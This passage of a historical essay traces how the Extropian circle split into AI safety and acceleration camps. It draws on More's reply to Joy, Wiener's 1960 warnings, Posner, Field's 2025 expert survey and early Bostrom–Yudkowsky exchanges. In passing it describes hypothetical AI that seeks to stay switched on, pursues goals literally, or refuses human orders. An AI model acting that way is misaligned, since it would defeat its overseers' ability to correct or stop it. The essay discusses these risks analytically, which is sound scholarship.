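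Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky could be hopeful at such odds because they thought waiting would not improve them. They therefore disagreed with today's safety camp about *x* at least as much as about *p*. The later Yudkowsky thought careful people could design a safe mind in advance, which makes *x* large. Max More thought there was practically no chance that everyone would renounce the technology, and that a partial renunciation would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the malicious, which makes *x* negative.

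More made this argument in his reply to Joy, Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (May 2000). He suspected that he and Joy differed about values as well as facts. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that people ignore because it happens to one person at a time. He found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate", and wrote that renouncing these technologies might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, given the value of free inquiry and progress. Better evidence about *p* and *x* therefore might not have changed his mind. Different estimates explain much of the split, provided they include estimates of what delay can achieve, but More's position also depended on his values.

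### People who reached the fear by other routes

The simplest explanation of why both camps came from one place is selection. People who thought superintelligence was impossible had no reason to hope for it or fear it, and they did not frequent the Extropians list. Members still disagreed about some premises. Finney (1998) quoted a message in which Hanson noted that he and More both disputed Vinge's claim about how quickly the change would come.

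*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar pattern among 111 AI experts. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals will seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The experts who knew least about such ideas worried least. The arguments may persuade people who meet them, or worried people may go looking for them. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the figures are rough.

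The survey also shows that people can favour speed without holding any of the Extropians' beliefs. Experts who wanted general AI soon tended to see it as a tool that people could always turn off, while Extropians who hoped to become posthuman expected far more from it.

Norbert Wiener reached the same fear independently before this circle existed, which suggests that the fear didn't depend on belonging to it. Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after ten to twenty hours, a program that learned to play draughts could beat the person who had written it. He concluded from this that machines can go beyond their designers' limitations, and that people may not understand what a fast machine is doing until it is too late to stop it.

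He also worried about machines that pursue their goals literally. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He thought people want a mechanical slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. None of these concerns requires an intelligence explosion or a posthuman future.

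The other outsiders are less independent. Bill Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and read part of Kurzweil's next book. He found it too optimistic, and Moravec's book on robots then frightened him further. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, was calm about the same prospect and said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy got his forecast from the optimists but saw it as a danger, much as Yudkowsky did.

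In 2016 Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and Allan Dafoe warned about deploying a machine more intelligent than the people who had specified its objectives. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, they wrote that Wiener had clearly stated the problem in 1960. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had been out for two years by then, so Russell's warning is better evidence that the argument can stand without transhumanism than that he discovered it independently. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Field names among the prominent scientists who think intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, came to the question after decades of work on neural networks, and he too spoke out when the argument was already widely known. The legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the danger in a 2004 book, is a clearer case of independent discovery. MIRI later judged his analysis apparently independent of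 Yudkowsky and Bostrom, though largely consistent with theirs. Unlike them, he feared that machines would become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species".

The fear would therefore have existed without the Extropians. They were unusual because the same people felt both the hope and the fear. Wiener and Posner had no plan to build a superintelligence, so they had nothing to give up when they saw the danger. Selection explains why the Extropians' quarrel was so intimate, but not which side each member took.

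### A danger that called for the state

Joy's fears quickly led him to call for the world to give up the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. International bans on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He admitted that inspectors would need unprecedented access to commercial laboratories, which would reduce privacy and freedom.

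For a libertarian, this drawback was close to decisive. Max More called voluntary renunciation a "utopian fantasy" and said adding coercion would turn it into a dystopia. He observed that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are much easier to detect than the technologies he was discussing. Yudkowsky's rule against suppressing other people's technologies came from the same tradition.

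But the split is older than the dispute over the state. When Yudkowsky stopped favouring haste in 2002, he did not ask any government to act, and in 2016 he still doubted that a law could hold AI back for long. For years both sides agreed that bans were hopeless and argued about whether their own friends should go on building. Libertarian politics cannot have caused that argument. It probably helps explain why the safety camp took two decades longer than Joy to demand a halt, and why the quarrel then became much more bitter. Not everyone kept to those politics, since Yudkowsky now imagines two governments bombing a third one's data centres.

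### Money, careers and status

In 2000 Brian Atkins was funding an institute whose purpose was to build an AI, and the field respected people who wrote programs. Yudkowsky risked both his funding and his standing when he decided that he was not ready to start writing it. His sense of duty to Atkins prompted his first doubt, but a cynic would have expected him to keep that doubt to himself.

Large sums came later, and they went to both sides. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Thiel appears to have stopped giving in this area after 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, which was building the technology MIRI feared. The money came too late to have divided the two camps, but it made them larger and gave people jobs that depended on them.

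Employment may still keep the camps apart. When Field asked experts whether people overstate catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. A job may change people's opinions, or people may choose jobs that suit the opinions they already have. One survey cannot show which is true. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after they changed employers. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about a danger in the work that had made his name, is a single case against the idea that salaries determine opinions.

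### One man's change of mind

The split does not seem to have been an accident of Yudkowsky's biography, because Bostrom saw the problem first. In January 1997 he sent the list a message, *Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), asking readers to consider a superintelligence that understands its own workings and can rewire itself at will, for instance with a robot arm. By December 1998 he and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether such a mind would be moral, and in one message Bostrom (1998) wrote that its makers would have to define what it should pursue.

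In the same exchange, Yudkowsky had conceded that if morality did not bind superintelligences, "we have a REAL problem". He began to take that possibility seriously two years later. Den Otter pressed the same worry in 1999, and More assured Joy in 2000 that Extropians had been discussing "unfriendly AI" for some time. Someone from this circle would very probably have raised the alarm even if Yudkowsky had not.

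Yudkowsky's change of mind mattered more for the kind of safety camp that formed. He had an institute to redirect and soon a large readership, and he brought in donors such as Tallinn. Bostrom could have written *Superintelligence* without him, though perhaps as a different book and for a much smaller audience. A camp led by Bostrom might now be asking for a short pause before the most powerful systems go into use, which some accelerationists might accept. His 2026 advice suggests this, but he gave it after twenty years of arguing with Yudkowsky's ideas, so it is weak evidence of what he would have thought without them.

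In the acceleration camp, most of the hopeful Extropians kept the beliefs they had held in 1996, and the founders of e/acc took much of their philosophy from physics and Nick Land, so no single conversion explains that camp.
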